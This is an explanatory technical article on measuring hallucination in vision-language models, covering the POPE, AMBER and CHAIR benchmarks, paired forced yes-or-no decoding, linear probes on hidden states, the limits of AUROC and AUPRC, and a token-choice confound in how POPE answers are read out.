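# Forced yes-or-no answers and internal probes for measuring hallucination in vision-language models

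## Background: yes-or-no tests, captions and probes

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. Sometimes the text is fluent but describes something the image does not show, which researchers call hallucination. Some researchers look for it in the numbers the network computes to produce each word, as well as in the words.

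One method uses yes-or-no questions. The experimenter asks whether an object or property is in an image, inserts "Yes" into the model's output as its answer and records the model's internal activity, then does the same with "No". One of the two answers must be false. A probe, which is a small classifier, learns from many such recordings to tell false answers from true ones. It is less clear exactly what the probe has learned to recognise, because a false answer inserted by the experimenter is not quite the same as a mistake made by the model.

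Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with an oven, a sink and two white chairs, but no refrigerator. If the model writes that there is a refrigerator, that is an object hallucination. If it writes that the chairs are black, or that there are three of them, that is an attribute hallucination, which gives a real object a wrong property. A relation hallucination misstates the connection between two objects, for example by placing a chair against the oven when the chair is across the room. The definitions in *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset that marks hallucinations word by word, do not count the properties of a nonexistent object separately, so "a white refrigerator" is only an object hallucination.

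### From an image to the next word

Most open VLMs share a design named after the LLaVA family of models. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a vision encoder joined to a language model by a projection layer. The language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a long list of numbers (a vector). The encoder and projection layer turn the image into vectors of the same format.

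LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model that probing experiments still used in 2026, is a convenient example. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) reports that its encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and produces 576 visual tokens, one for each patch in a 24-by-24 grid. The projection then maps each token to a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the visual tokens join the question's tokens in a single sequence. Other models compress the image more. InternVL3.5-14B merges neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens per image, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026).

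The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Every layer updates the vector of every token, and the vector that comes out of a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Information moves between tokens through attention heads, and *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) counts 32 of these per layer, so 1,024 in the whole model. Each head computes three vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and converts the results into attention weights that sum to one:

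$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights.

A researcher can therefore record hidden states, head outputs or attention weights. Hidden states hold the running result of the computation. Head outputs hold what each head contributed to that result, and Zhang and colleagues feed these to their detector. Attention weights show only where each head got its information. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weights to four sums per head, the shares of attention on the system prompt (the standing instructions), the image, the user's text, and what the model has written so far. For LLaVA-1.5-7B that makes 4,096 numbers per token, which happens to equal the width of one hidden state.

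After the last layer, a final component converts the hidden state at the end of the sequence into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

The model then takes the most probable token, or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure. When the input ends in "Is there a refrigerator in the image?", the next-token logits for "Yes" and "No" largely determine the model's own answer, meaning the answer it gives without intervention. A rule that turns the output into a yes or a no is called a readout, and there is more than one.

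Fieback, Balar and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, plotted the log probabilities of true and hallucinated tokens and found that models frequently give high probability to the hallucinated ones. Low probability is therefore an unreliable sign of hallucination, which is much of the reason for also examining a model's internal states.

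### Yes-or-no tests

Measuring hallucination requires knowing what is in the image. For this, much of the field relies on COCO, a public collection of photographs in which people have outlined and labelled objects of 80 kinds. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) used COCO to build POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), now the standard yes-or-no test for object hallucination.

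They drew 500 COCO validation images with more than three labelled objects each and wrote six questions per image from a template, "Is there a … in the image?". Three questions name objects that are present and three name objects that are absent, so the correct answers split evenly between "Yes" and "No". The test comes in three versions, or splits, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen:

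- In the random split, any absent object will do. For the kitchen it might be a giraffe.
- In the popular split, the absent objects are those that occur most often in the dataset as a whole, perhaps a person or a car.
- In the adversarial split, they are those that most often appear alongside the objects really in the picture. Ovens and sinks tend to come with refrigerators, so this is where the refrigerator question belongs.

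Each split has 3,000 questions, and the three together have 9,000. The order of difficulty is what one would expect if models lean on what usually goes together. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, got 88.7% of the random questions right, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones. (Those models are now old, and three of the five said "Yes" to nearly everything.)

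POPE tests only whether an object is present. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended the yes-or-no format to attributes and relations, with 14,216 questions on 1,004 images. The researchers took their images from the unlabelled COCO test set and the photograph site Unsplash rather than the usual annotated datasets, arguing that models had trained on those and so scored too well. Their annotations cover 337 kinds of object.

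The questions include 7,628 about attributes, which are state (including colour and shape), number and action. For each attribute, the annotators recorded a correct value and an incorrect one, for example that a dog is lying down and not running. The question whose answer is "No" uses the incorrect value. For the kitchen, such questions would ask whether the chair is black or whether there are three chairs. Another 1,664 questions concern relations, which in AMBER means only whether two objects are in direct contact.

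The remaining 4,924 AMBER questions ask whether an object exists. Each names an absent object that the annotators thought a model might hallucinate, so the correct answer is always "No". This does little harm when the goal is to count a model's errors, but it matters a good deal when answers are forced, because the word "Yes" or "No" alone determines whether the answer is true.

### Caption tests

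In a yes-or-no test the experimenter picks the object to ask about, whereas in free generation the model writes an open description of the image. Free generation is closer to how people use these systems, but it is harder to score. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced the usual scoring method, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance).

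CHAIR works by matching words. A program splits the caption into words, makes each one singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" becomes the COCO category "person". It handles compounds separately so that "hot dog" doesn't count as "dog". The program then checks whether each object is in the image, using both the COCO object labels and the captions that people wrote for the same picture. Both sources have gaps. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, and people leave out much of what they see. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone inflated the hallucination rate by counting correct mentions as errors.

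Two rates come out of this:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

If a model says the kitchen has an oven, a sink, two chairs and a refrigerator, and one of these four kinds of COCO object is not in the image, the caption scores 1/4 on CHAIR's per-object rate and counts as a failure on its per-caption rate. CHAIR would not detect an invented kettle, because kettles are not among the 80 COCO categories. It also does not check color, so describing the chairs as black would not affect the score.

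The rates also vary with the wording of the prompt and the length of caption it requests. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for a brief description instead of a short caption, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Researchers now tend to use long captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, asks for a detailed description and allows up to 512 new tokens.

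Li and colleagues presented POPE as the more stable test, and reported that LLaVA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 across four wordings of the question. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that says "Yes" to every POPE question scores 66.7, and LLaVA said "Yes" at least 95% of the time with the standard wording. Its score may have changed little because it answered "Yes" to almost every question under all four wordings.

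For probing, CHAIR's labels are more useful than its rates. CHAIR labels each object word in a caption as hallucinated or faithful, and a classifier can train on those labels.

### Probes and their scores

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name and compared probes to thermometers: one can insert them at many points in a network and take readings without changing what the network does. A linear probe takes a recorded vector *h*, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds everything up with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability:

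$$p(\text{hallucinated}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probability is high on recordings with the label "hallucinated" and low on the others. The VLM stays frozen.

*Grounding Probes* (2026), which applies the method to text models, argues for a linear probe because it recovers only what the hidden states already encode in linear form. A more powerful probe can compute the answer itself, making it impossible to tell what the model encoded from what the probe added. Even a linear probe's score needs a baseline, however. When Alain and Bengio put probes into a small, untrained network for reading handwritten digits, the error still fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers.

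*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the comparisons that researchers have tried. One is a control task, in which researchers shuffle the labels so that only memorising can help, and see how far the score drops. Belinkov's larger worry is that a probe is separate from the model it reads. A successful probe shows that the recordings correlate with the label, but not that the model uses that information when it produces its answer.

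The probe must also be tested on images it was not trained on. POPE has 18 questions on each photograph across its three splits, and if questions about the same photograph appeared in both the training and test sets, a probe could score better by recognising the photograph. Wang, Jin and colleagues therefore divide their data by image, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated example a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1, although many papers multiply these values by 100.

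AUROC does not depend on how common hallucinations are, so it can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated words and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. If half of 1,000 words are hallucinated, it flags 450 words, 400 of them correctly. If only 100 of the 1,000 are hallucinated, it flags 170 words and only 80 correctly, but its AUROC is the same. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches. The area under the curve of precision against recall at every possible threshold (AUPRC) does fall when hallucinations are rare. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC of about the proportion of hallucinated examples, which is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.1 where one word in ten is hallucinated.

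Real captions are unbalanced like this. When Fieback and colleagues ran InstructBLIP on COCO images, CHAIR marked 10.13% of the object words as hallucinated, and their logistic-regression detector scored 91.8 on AUROC but 61.4 on AUPRC.

Statisticians disagree about whether AUROC or AUPRC is more trustworthy. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC curves are easy to misread when one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, replied that AUPRC is not generally better in such cases and can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are common. For hallucination probes, an AUPRC from a balanced yes-or-no test is not directly comparable with one from captions, and a reader needs the hallucination rate to interpret either.

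### Forced decoding

Researchers can record a model's internal activity after a response has been written. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) note in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* that the hidden states behind a response depend only on the prompt and the part of the response written so far. Anyone who has the prompt and the response can therefore rebuild the states by running both through the model together. This technique is called forced decoding, or teacher forcing.

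A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, and each next word is chosen outside the layers, after the logits are computed. The computation is therefore the same whether the model chose a word or someone else put it in the sequence, and one pass over the finished text yields every hidden state.

The simplest way to use a probe is to feed a model text it has already written and read its hidden states. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of text models that answer in a mixture of Hindi and English, does this with several thousand of each model's own answers. It reads the hidden states at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer, because predicting a false answer before it begins is a different finding from detecting one after it is complete.

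But the text need not come from the same model, or from any model. The detector in *Grounding Probes* reads the internal states of an "observer" model as it processes responses written by any system. An experimenter can also supply a sentence that the model would never have produced, and the model's states will be the same as if it had produced the sentence itself. Experimenters need to test whether these states resemble those of a natural mistake. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on hallucinations they had made by editing either the response or its source text, and found that these probes did poorly on hallucinations that arose on their own.

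Forced decoding lets an experimenter run the same yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer forced. Wang, Jin and colleagues did this for all 9,000 POPE questions, which gave 18,000 recordings, half of them with a false answer. The position at which the hidden states are read is critical, because they are identical in both runs up to the end of the question. They first differ at the answer token, where the model's input is "Yes" in one run and "No" in the other.

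## What a forced answer measures: the logic of the labels

Each question has two candidate answers, "Yes" and "No". A forced answer is a candidate that the experimenter puts into the model's output, whatever the model would have written. Paired forcing means forcing both candidates on the same image and question:

1. Give the model the kitchen photograph and the question "Is there a refrigerator in the image?"
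2. Append "Yes", run the model over the whole sequence and record its internal activity at the answer token.
3. Replace "Yes" with "No", run the model again and record the same position.
4. Look up the annotation. The kitchen has no refrigerator, so the correct answer is "No".
5. Label the "Yes" recording as hallucinated, because it contradicts the annotation, and the "No" recording as faithful.

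Li, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*, used this procedure to compare several kinds of hallucination detector. They made two entries for every question, which turned the 3,000 questions in each POPE split into 6,000 examples, and gave balance between the two classes as the reason. Zhang, Wu and colleagues followed their recipe for VIB-Probe. (The one example they print has its labels the wrong way round, with "Yes" marked as hallucinated where the correct answer is "Yes". This is presumably a slip. Reversing every label would not change the AUROC anyway, since the probe would learn the opposite sign.)

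The idea was applied to text before images. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) answered each question in their text datasets both ways and recorded the hidden states of six language models. They wanted to recover what a model represents as true "independent of what a model says", and trained their probe without any labels. A follow-up, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), explains that this is possible because the experimenter knows that the two members of a pair have opposite truth values, even without knowing which is which. The experiments on VLMs keep the pairs but add the labels.

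### False statements and model mistakes

Write *I* for the image, *q* for the question, *c* for the candidate and *a\** for the annotated answer. The label under paired forcing is

$$y_{\text{forced}}(I, q, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \neq a^*(I,q) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means hallucinated. The model does not appear anywhere in this rule. *UHP Detection* (2026), which tests whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, uses the other common definition. There a hallucination occurs when the model's own answer, *â*, disagrees with the annotation:

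$$y_{\text{own}}(I, q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{a}(I,q) \neq a^*(I,q) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two rules look alike but count different things. An experimenter could write out every forced label before choosing a model to test. In the experiments of Wang, Jin and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 answered 65.7% of POPE questions correctly and Qwen3.5 answered 89.7%, yet paired forcing on all 9,000 questions gives each model 9,000 "hallucinated" recordings. A model that never made a mistake would also get 9,000. The forced label marks a false statement in the output, whether or not the model would have made that mistake on its own.

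Take a model that is right on 88 of 100 questions. Forcing both candidates gives 200 recordings:

| | The model would have chosen this candidate | The model would have chosen the other one |
|---|---|---|
| True candidate | 88 | 12 |
| False candidate | 12 | 88 |

Only 12 of the 100 false recordings reproduce errors the model makes when not forced. The other 88 contain statements it would have avoided. This problem gets worse as the model improves, because at 99% accuracy only one false recording in a hundred is a real error.

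Li, Geng and colleagues argue that supplied text is still informative, because a model that can recognise hallucinations will assign sensible probabilities to text it did not write. In their illustration, the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 when it writes the word, and gives "dog" 0.1 when an experimenter supplies that word. But the illustration also points to a problem with the method, because a model that had really hallucinated a dog would have given "dog" the high probability.

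Li, Geng and colleagues also tested whether the source of the text mattered, using LLaVA-1.5-7B on captions it had written and captions it had not. They concluded that the methods are insensitive to the source, since some detectors did better on one set and some on the other. The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion, because the two sets came from different datasets with different annotations, and each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of text. It shows that a probe can learn from either source, but not that a probe trained on supplied text will detect the model's own errors. CH-Wang and colleagues' probes for text models did poorly when tested on a similar transfer.

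Paired forcing has two advantages. It yields as many false candidates from an accurate model as from any other, even though an accurate model makes few errors of its own to train on. Every image and every question also appears once in each class, so a probe cannot succeed by learning that cluttered photographs or questions about handbags tend to go with hallucination.

Four further consequences follow from the labelling rule by argument, and the published results below only illustrate them.

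### Why the probe has to read the answer

The "Yes" and "No" runs are identical until the answer token, so a detector that uses only the earlier tokens gives the true and false candidates in each pair the same score. Over a set of complete pairs, the true and false candidates therefore have the same distribution of scores, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

This rules out the hidden state at the last token of the question, however much it reveals about the picture. It also rules out the entropy of the next-token distribution, a common measure of uncertainty:

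$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

The entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, but it is computed before the answer is chosen, so it is the same for both candidates. The forced token's probability can differ between the two runs, because the experimenter looks up "Yes" in one and "No" in the other, using the same distribution. A detector can therefore use only this probability and the model's internal state at or after the forced token to tell the two answers apart.

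The results of Li, Geng and colleagues fit this well. Across four models and the three POPE splits, entropy scored between 48.5 and 51.4 on AUPRC, where guessing scored 48.73. The forced token's negative log probability, −log *p*(*c*), scored between 77.4 and 97.0. (Guessing would score exactly 50 on complete pairs, so the 48.73 suggests that their division into training and test data separated some pairs.)

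The derivation can also be used to check other papers. Wang, Jin and colleagues report an AUROC of 80.14 for entropy on POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B. If the test set consists of complete pairs, entropy cannot reach that score when it is computed from the distribution from which the model picks its answer. Either the entropy was computed one position later, where the model predicts what follows "Yes" or "No", or some of the pairs were incomplete.

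Including tokens after the answer can also weaken the signal. When Li, Geng and colleagues added a full stop after each answer and averaged the negative log probabilities of the two tokens, the score for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split fell from 86.8 to 58.5. The full stop counts for half of the average, but its probability depends little on whether the image contains a refrigerator.

### The label is an exclusive-or

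An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The two conditions here are that the candidate is "Yes" and that the correct answer is "Yes". Whether the candidate is "Yes" or "No" is its answer polarity. For the kitchen:

| Question | Correct answer | Forced answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an oven? | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Is there an oven? | Yes | No | Hallucinated |
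| Is there a refrigerator? | No | Yes | Hallucinated |
| Is there a refrigerator? | No | No | Faithful |

Neither column predicts the label without the other. This matters for linear probes, which can only add up contributions. Let *a* be +1 for a forced "Yes" and −1 for a forced "No", and let *t* be +1 when the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No". The candidate is true when the product *at* is +1 and false when it is −1. Now suppose the hidden state contains both facts, but only separately:

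$$h = a\,u + t\,v + \text{noise}$$

where *u* and *v* are two directions in the space of hidden states. A linear probe can turn this into a score α*a* + β*t*, for any weights α and β. The two faithful rows of the table then score α+β and −α−β, and the two hallucinated rows score α−β and −α+β. For every comparison that a hallucinated row wins, there is a mirror-image comparison that it loses. On a balanced set the AUROC is therefore 0.5 whatever the weights, even though the state contains everything needed to work out the label. (Accuracy is more forgiving. A single threshold can get three of the four rows right, so such a probe could reach 75%.)

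For a linear probe to work on all the data together, the state needs a third component:

$$h = a\,u + t\,v + at\,w + \text{noise}$$

The model must already have combined the forced word with the content of the image. Attention could do this. It multiplies a query from the answer token by keys from the image, so "Yes" and "No" can direct attention differently depending on what the image contains.

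The type of probe therefore affects what a good score means. Wang, Jin and colleagues use a linear probe, so its success is evidence that their recordings already hold the combination. Li, Geng and colleagues use a neural network with three hidden layers, which could do the multiplication itself.

Finding *at* with a linear probe does not show that the model was checking its answer, because the model could represent this combination for other reasons. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, describes truth as "fundamentally an XOR in the contrast pair approach" and considers whether models compute such features because they are useful or whether the features may be accidental by-products of some other computation.

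Burns and colleagues dealt with the answer word directly. They pointed out that the two members of a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and that only the second difference was of interest. So they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and did the same for "No":

$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^{+}) = \phi(x_i^{+}) - \mu^{+}, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^{-}) = \phi(x_i^{-}) - \mu^{-}$$

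On balanced data this removes *au* and leaves *tv* and *atw*. Their training objective then requires the two probabilities of being true in each pair to add up to one. Only a component that changes sign when the answer changes can satisfy this and also give confident predictions, which favours *atw* over *tv*. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) uses the same subtraction, but discusses evidence that much of the method's success comes from the pairs and standard unsupervised learning, and that the consistency requirement may matter little.

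If the experimenter keeps only the forced "Yes" recordings, *a* is fixed at +1 and the label depends on *t* alone. A probe can then succeed just by detecting that the object is absent, so controls that test each polarity separately need careful interpretation.

A detector's AUROC also depends on the balance of the questions. If "No" is the correct answer to a share *s* of the questions, a detector that uses only the forced word and always scores "Yes" as more suspicious gets an AUROC of exactly *s*. On POPE that is 0.5. AMBER's existence questions all have "No" as the correct answer. If its other questions divide evenly, *s* is about 0.67, and the detector would reach that score without using the image, the question or the model.

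### A good score with no ability to detect errors

Swapping "Yes" for "No" changes both whether the answer is true and whether it is the one the model would have given. In an accurate model, the false answer is usually also the one the model would not have given, so a detector can score well on forced pairs by picking out the rejected answer.

Return to the model that is right on 88 of 100 questions, and suppose it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 every time and the other answer 0.01. A simple detector scores each candidate by its improbability, 1 − *p*. Of the 100 false candidates, 88 score 0.99 and 12 score 0.01. For the true candidates the numbers are the other way round. Draw one false and one true candidate at random:

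- The false one scores higher with probability 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7744.
- The two scores tie with probability 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.2112, and AUROC counts half of the ties, which adds 0.1056.

The total is 0.88, which is the model's accuracy. Despite its high score on forced pairs, the same detector can't distinguish the model's own wrong answers from its correct ones. All 100 answers have a probability of 0.99, including the 12 wrong ones, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50.

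Real models are not equally confident every time, and the example generalises. Let *A* be the model's accuracy, and assume that the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to one. For the improbability score,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{forced}} = A^2 + 2A(1-A)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}}$$

To see why, draw a false candidate from one question and a true candidate from another. With probability *A*² the model is right on both questions, so the false candidate is less probable than the true one. With probability (1−*A*)² it is wrong on both, so the false candidate is more probable. In the remaining cases the model is right on only one question, and the detector ranks the pair correctly if the model was less confident in its wrong answer than in its right one. The AUROC on own answers measures how often this happens.

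At 88% accuracy, the formula maps own-answer scores from 0 to 1 onto forced scores from 0.77 to 0.99, so a small difference in forced scores can correspond to a large difference in own-answer scores. Wang, Jin and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B answers 86.4% of POPE questions correctly and that the improbability score has a forced AUROC of 93.3. For Qwen3-VL-8B the figures are 89.5% and 90.2. The formula then gives own-answer AUROCs of about 0.79 for LLaVA and 0.54 for Qwen. These estimates are rough because the published numbers are averages over three splits and the result is sensitive to small changes in accuracy. Still, the improbability score seems to give a fairly useful warning for LLaVA and almost none for Qwen, even though the forced scores are only three points apart.

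A probe on internal states uses more information than one probability, and it may well do better on real errors, but the forced score alone cannot establish this. A detector that scores every candidate the model would reject above every candidate it would choose can still reach an AUROC of at most 1 − (1−*A*)², which is 0.98 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE. The attention probe of Wang, Jin and colleagues is below that limit, at about 0.97.

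The forced test can also underrate a useful measure. When a model chooses between two answers, entropy is high exactly when confidence is low, so entropy and improbability rank the model's own answers in the same order and are equally useful for finding its errors. On forced pairs, however, entropy always scores 0.5, while improbability scores 0.88 or more for the example model whenever the model's confidence is at all informative. Paired forcing removes the difficulty of the question as a clue, even though difficulty can help people judge when to distrust a model.

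Research on text models suggests that detection results on supplied answers may not hold for freely written ones. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets. In the four "teacher-forced" datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A baseline that compares only the wording of the answers, using no model internals, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these four. On one of the two datasets of freely written answers, two trained probes reached about 0.91, while on the other all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

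The comparison applies only in part. "Teacher-forced" has a different meaning there, and the datasets differ in subject and in who labelled them. One-word answers also leave no room for differences in wording, so a detector can't use that shortcut on a balanced yes-or-no test. But the results show how much a detector's score can depend on where the answers came from.

### What the 50% share does to precision

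Under paired forcing exactly half of the examples are false. Models get far fewer of their own answers wrong, and precision falls as errors become rarer. If a detector catches a fraction *r* of the false answers and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the true ones, and a fraction π of all answers are false, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *DHCP*, trained detectors on the attention patterns behind models' own answers. Only about 10–20% of these answers were wrong, so they had to sample the errors more heavily during training. In one test, InstructBLIP got 11,550 of 81,612 questions wrong, or 14.2%. The detector caught 78.4% of these errors and wrongly flagged 7.2% of the correct answers. Its precision was therefore 64.1%, meaning that more than one in three warnings were false alarms. With the same two rates on a set where half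 the answers were wrong, its precision would be 91.6%, and only about one warning in twelve would be a false alarm.

That calculation assumes that *r* and *f* are the same for the model's own answers as for forced answers, but they may differ. In the 88-in-100 example, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 on improbability flags 100 of the 200 forced candidates, 88 of them correctly. It flags none of the model's own answers, so it misses all 12 errors.

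## Evidence from outputs: how the yes or no is read

Several tokens in a model's vocabulary spell "yes", so experimenters have to choose how to read the model's own answer. This choice can change a POPE result by more than many methods for reducing hallucination do, and it determines which of the model's own answers count as errors. The spelling differences between tokens also determine which token an experimenter should force.

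### Three kinds of readout

One method lets the model write its answer and then searches the text. A public scoring script for POPE, *eval pope*, keeps everything before the first full stop, deletes the commas and splits the rest into words. If the words include "No", "no" or "not", the script counts the answer as a no. It counts anything else as a yes, including an empty reply and "I cannot see a refrigerator", which contains none of those three words.

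*ESC* (2026), which presents a self-correction method for VLMs, uses a more careful parser. It checks whether the reply starts with "yes" or "no", then looks for phrases such as "there is no" and "cannot see", then for the first whole word "yes" or "no". If all these checks fail, it records "unknown". The refrigerator sentence would presumably count as a "no" here, so a model that answers in full sentences could get different hallucination rates from the two parsers for the same text.

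Another readout compares the logits for "yes" and "no" at the answer position, without using the generated text. This is fast, never returns "unknown" and gives a margin as well as a decision. But the experimenter has to choose which two tokens to compare, and a vocabulary may have separate entries for "yes" and "Yes", each with and without a leading space.

The third kind therefore compares sets of spellings. With *Y* as the set of tokens that spell yes and *N* as the set that spell no, the answer is yes when

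$$\max_{i \in Y} z_i > \max_{j \in N} z_j$$

The maximum is the right choice if the model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. If that token is in one of the two sets, the rule gives the answer the model would write, except in exact ties.

### 9,000 questions and two unused tokens

Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, measured how much the choice of tokens matters. While they were trying to reproduce a published method for reducing hallucination, their unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B reached an F1 of 82.21 on POPE's adversarial split, higher than the published baselines of 73.54, 79.30 and 81.00. They looked for the reason in the evaluation code and found that it compares token 3582 ("yes") with token 1217 ("no"), both in lower case and without a leading space.

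They then ran the model on all 9,000 POPE questions with greedy decoding and recorded the first token of each answer. Tokens 3582 and 1217 never appeared. The model produced token 3869 ("Yes" with a leading space) 3,893 times and token 1939 ("No" with a leading space) 5,107 times.

The space comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. LLaVA-1.5 inherits its tokenizer from the text model LLaMA-2, and this tokenizer attaches the space between two words to the second word. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by a colon. The answer is the next word on that line, so its token begins with a space. The two-token readout compared the spellings without the space, which the model was unlikely to produce.

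The two-token readout always matched the model's answer when the model said "Yes", but often differed when it said "No". On the adversarial split, the model answered "No" 1,644 times, and the readout turned 924 of these answers into a yes. In 660 of those cases the object was absent, so a correct answer became a false alarm. In the other 264 the object was present, so a wrong answer became a correct one.

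F1 counts true positives (TP, present objects that get a yes), false positives (FP, absent objects that get a yes) and false negatives (FN, present objects that get a no):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

On the adversarial split, the readout with four spellings of each word gives an F1 of 2,348/(2,348 + 182 + 326), or 82.21, and the two-token readout gives 2,876/(2,876 + 842 + 62), or 76.08. The scores differ by 6.13 points even though the model outputs are identical. The difference is 5.4 points on the popular split and 3.2 on the random split. Accuracy on the adversarial split falls much further than F1, from 83.1% to 69.9%, because F1 does not count correct rejections of absent objects.

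The two unused tokens carried some information. When the model had wrongly answered "No", the two-token readout changed the answer to yes 81% of the time on every split. When the model had correctly answered "No", it did so 50% of the time on the adversarial split, 41% on the popular and 31% on the random. So the comparison still depended on the image, but it leaned strongly towards yes. Jayakumar and Thilak had saved only which of the two logits was larger, so they could not tell how far either was below the winning token's logit.

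They don't claim that this readout has spoiled anyone's results. They surveyed six papers that report gains for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split, and none states which readout it used. Five of the six gains are smaller than 6.13 points. The baselines for this one model range from 73.54 to 82.07, but differences in prompts, decoding or numerical precision could also explain that spread. Their own run compressed the model's weights to four bits, which may have changed its answers. A gain measured within one paper is still informative if the baseline and the improved score come from the same readout at the same precision.

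Wang, Jin and colleagues report 86.4% accuracy for this model over all three splits, alongside their forced-answer experiments. That figure looks sound, since the audit's counts give 85.8% over the same 9,000 questions with the right spellings, compared with 75.6% with the two unused tokens.

Forced answers should use the token that the model itself writes. An experimenter who forced the lower-case "yes" without a space would record the model's response to a token it never produced in 9,000 runs. A probe might still separate true from false candidates in such recordings, but they would resemble recordings of the model's own answers even less than those of forced answers normally do.

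### The same readouts on other models

Jayakumar and Thilak repeated the comparison on four more VLMs, with 9,000 questions each. They added a text parser and a readout that looks up the single-token spellings of "yes" and "no" in each model's own tokenizer. The F1 scores on the adversarial split were:

| Model | Two LLaVA-1.5 tokens | Eight LLaVA-1.5 tokens | Model's own tokens | Parsed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
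| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.7 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 70.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-LLaMA2-7B | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 66.7 | 0.0 | 84.6 | 84.6 |

An F1 of 66.7 is again the score for answering yes to every question, and a model scores 0 if it never says yes when the object is present. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B has a real F1 of 85.2, but it appears to behave in either of these ways when its answers are read with LLaVA-1.5's token numbers, depending on which numbers are used. Those numbers stand for unrelated tokens in the vocabularies of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and Qwen2-VL. The Mistral tokenizer also splits a space followed by "Yes" into two tokens, so the correct spelling for that model is "Yes" without the space.

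Parsing failed only on InstructBLIP. The text decoded by the audit's program did not begin with the answer, and the parser, which takes the first "yes" or "no" among up to six tokens, took it from the wrong place. This produced the all-yes score of 66.7 on all three splits, while the logits gave 81.8 to 88.2. Jayakumar and Thilak therefore recommend comparing logits, with spellings taken from the model's tokenizer, and logging the generated token for every question.

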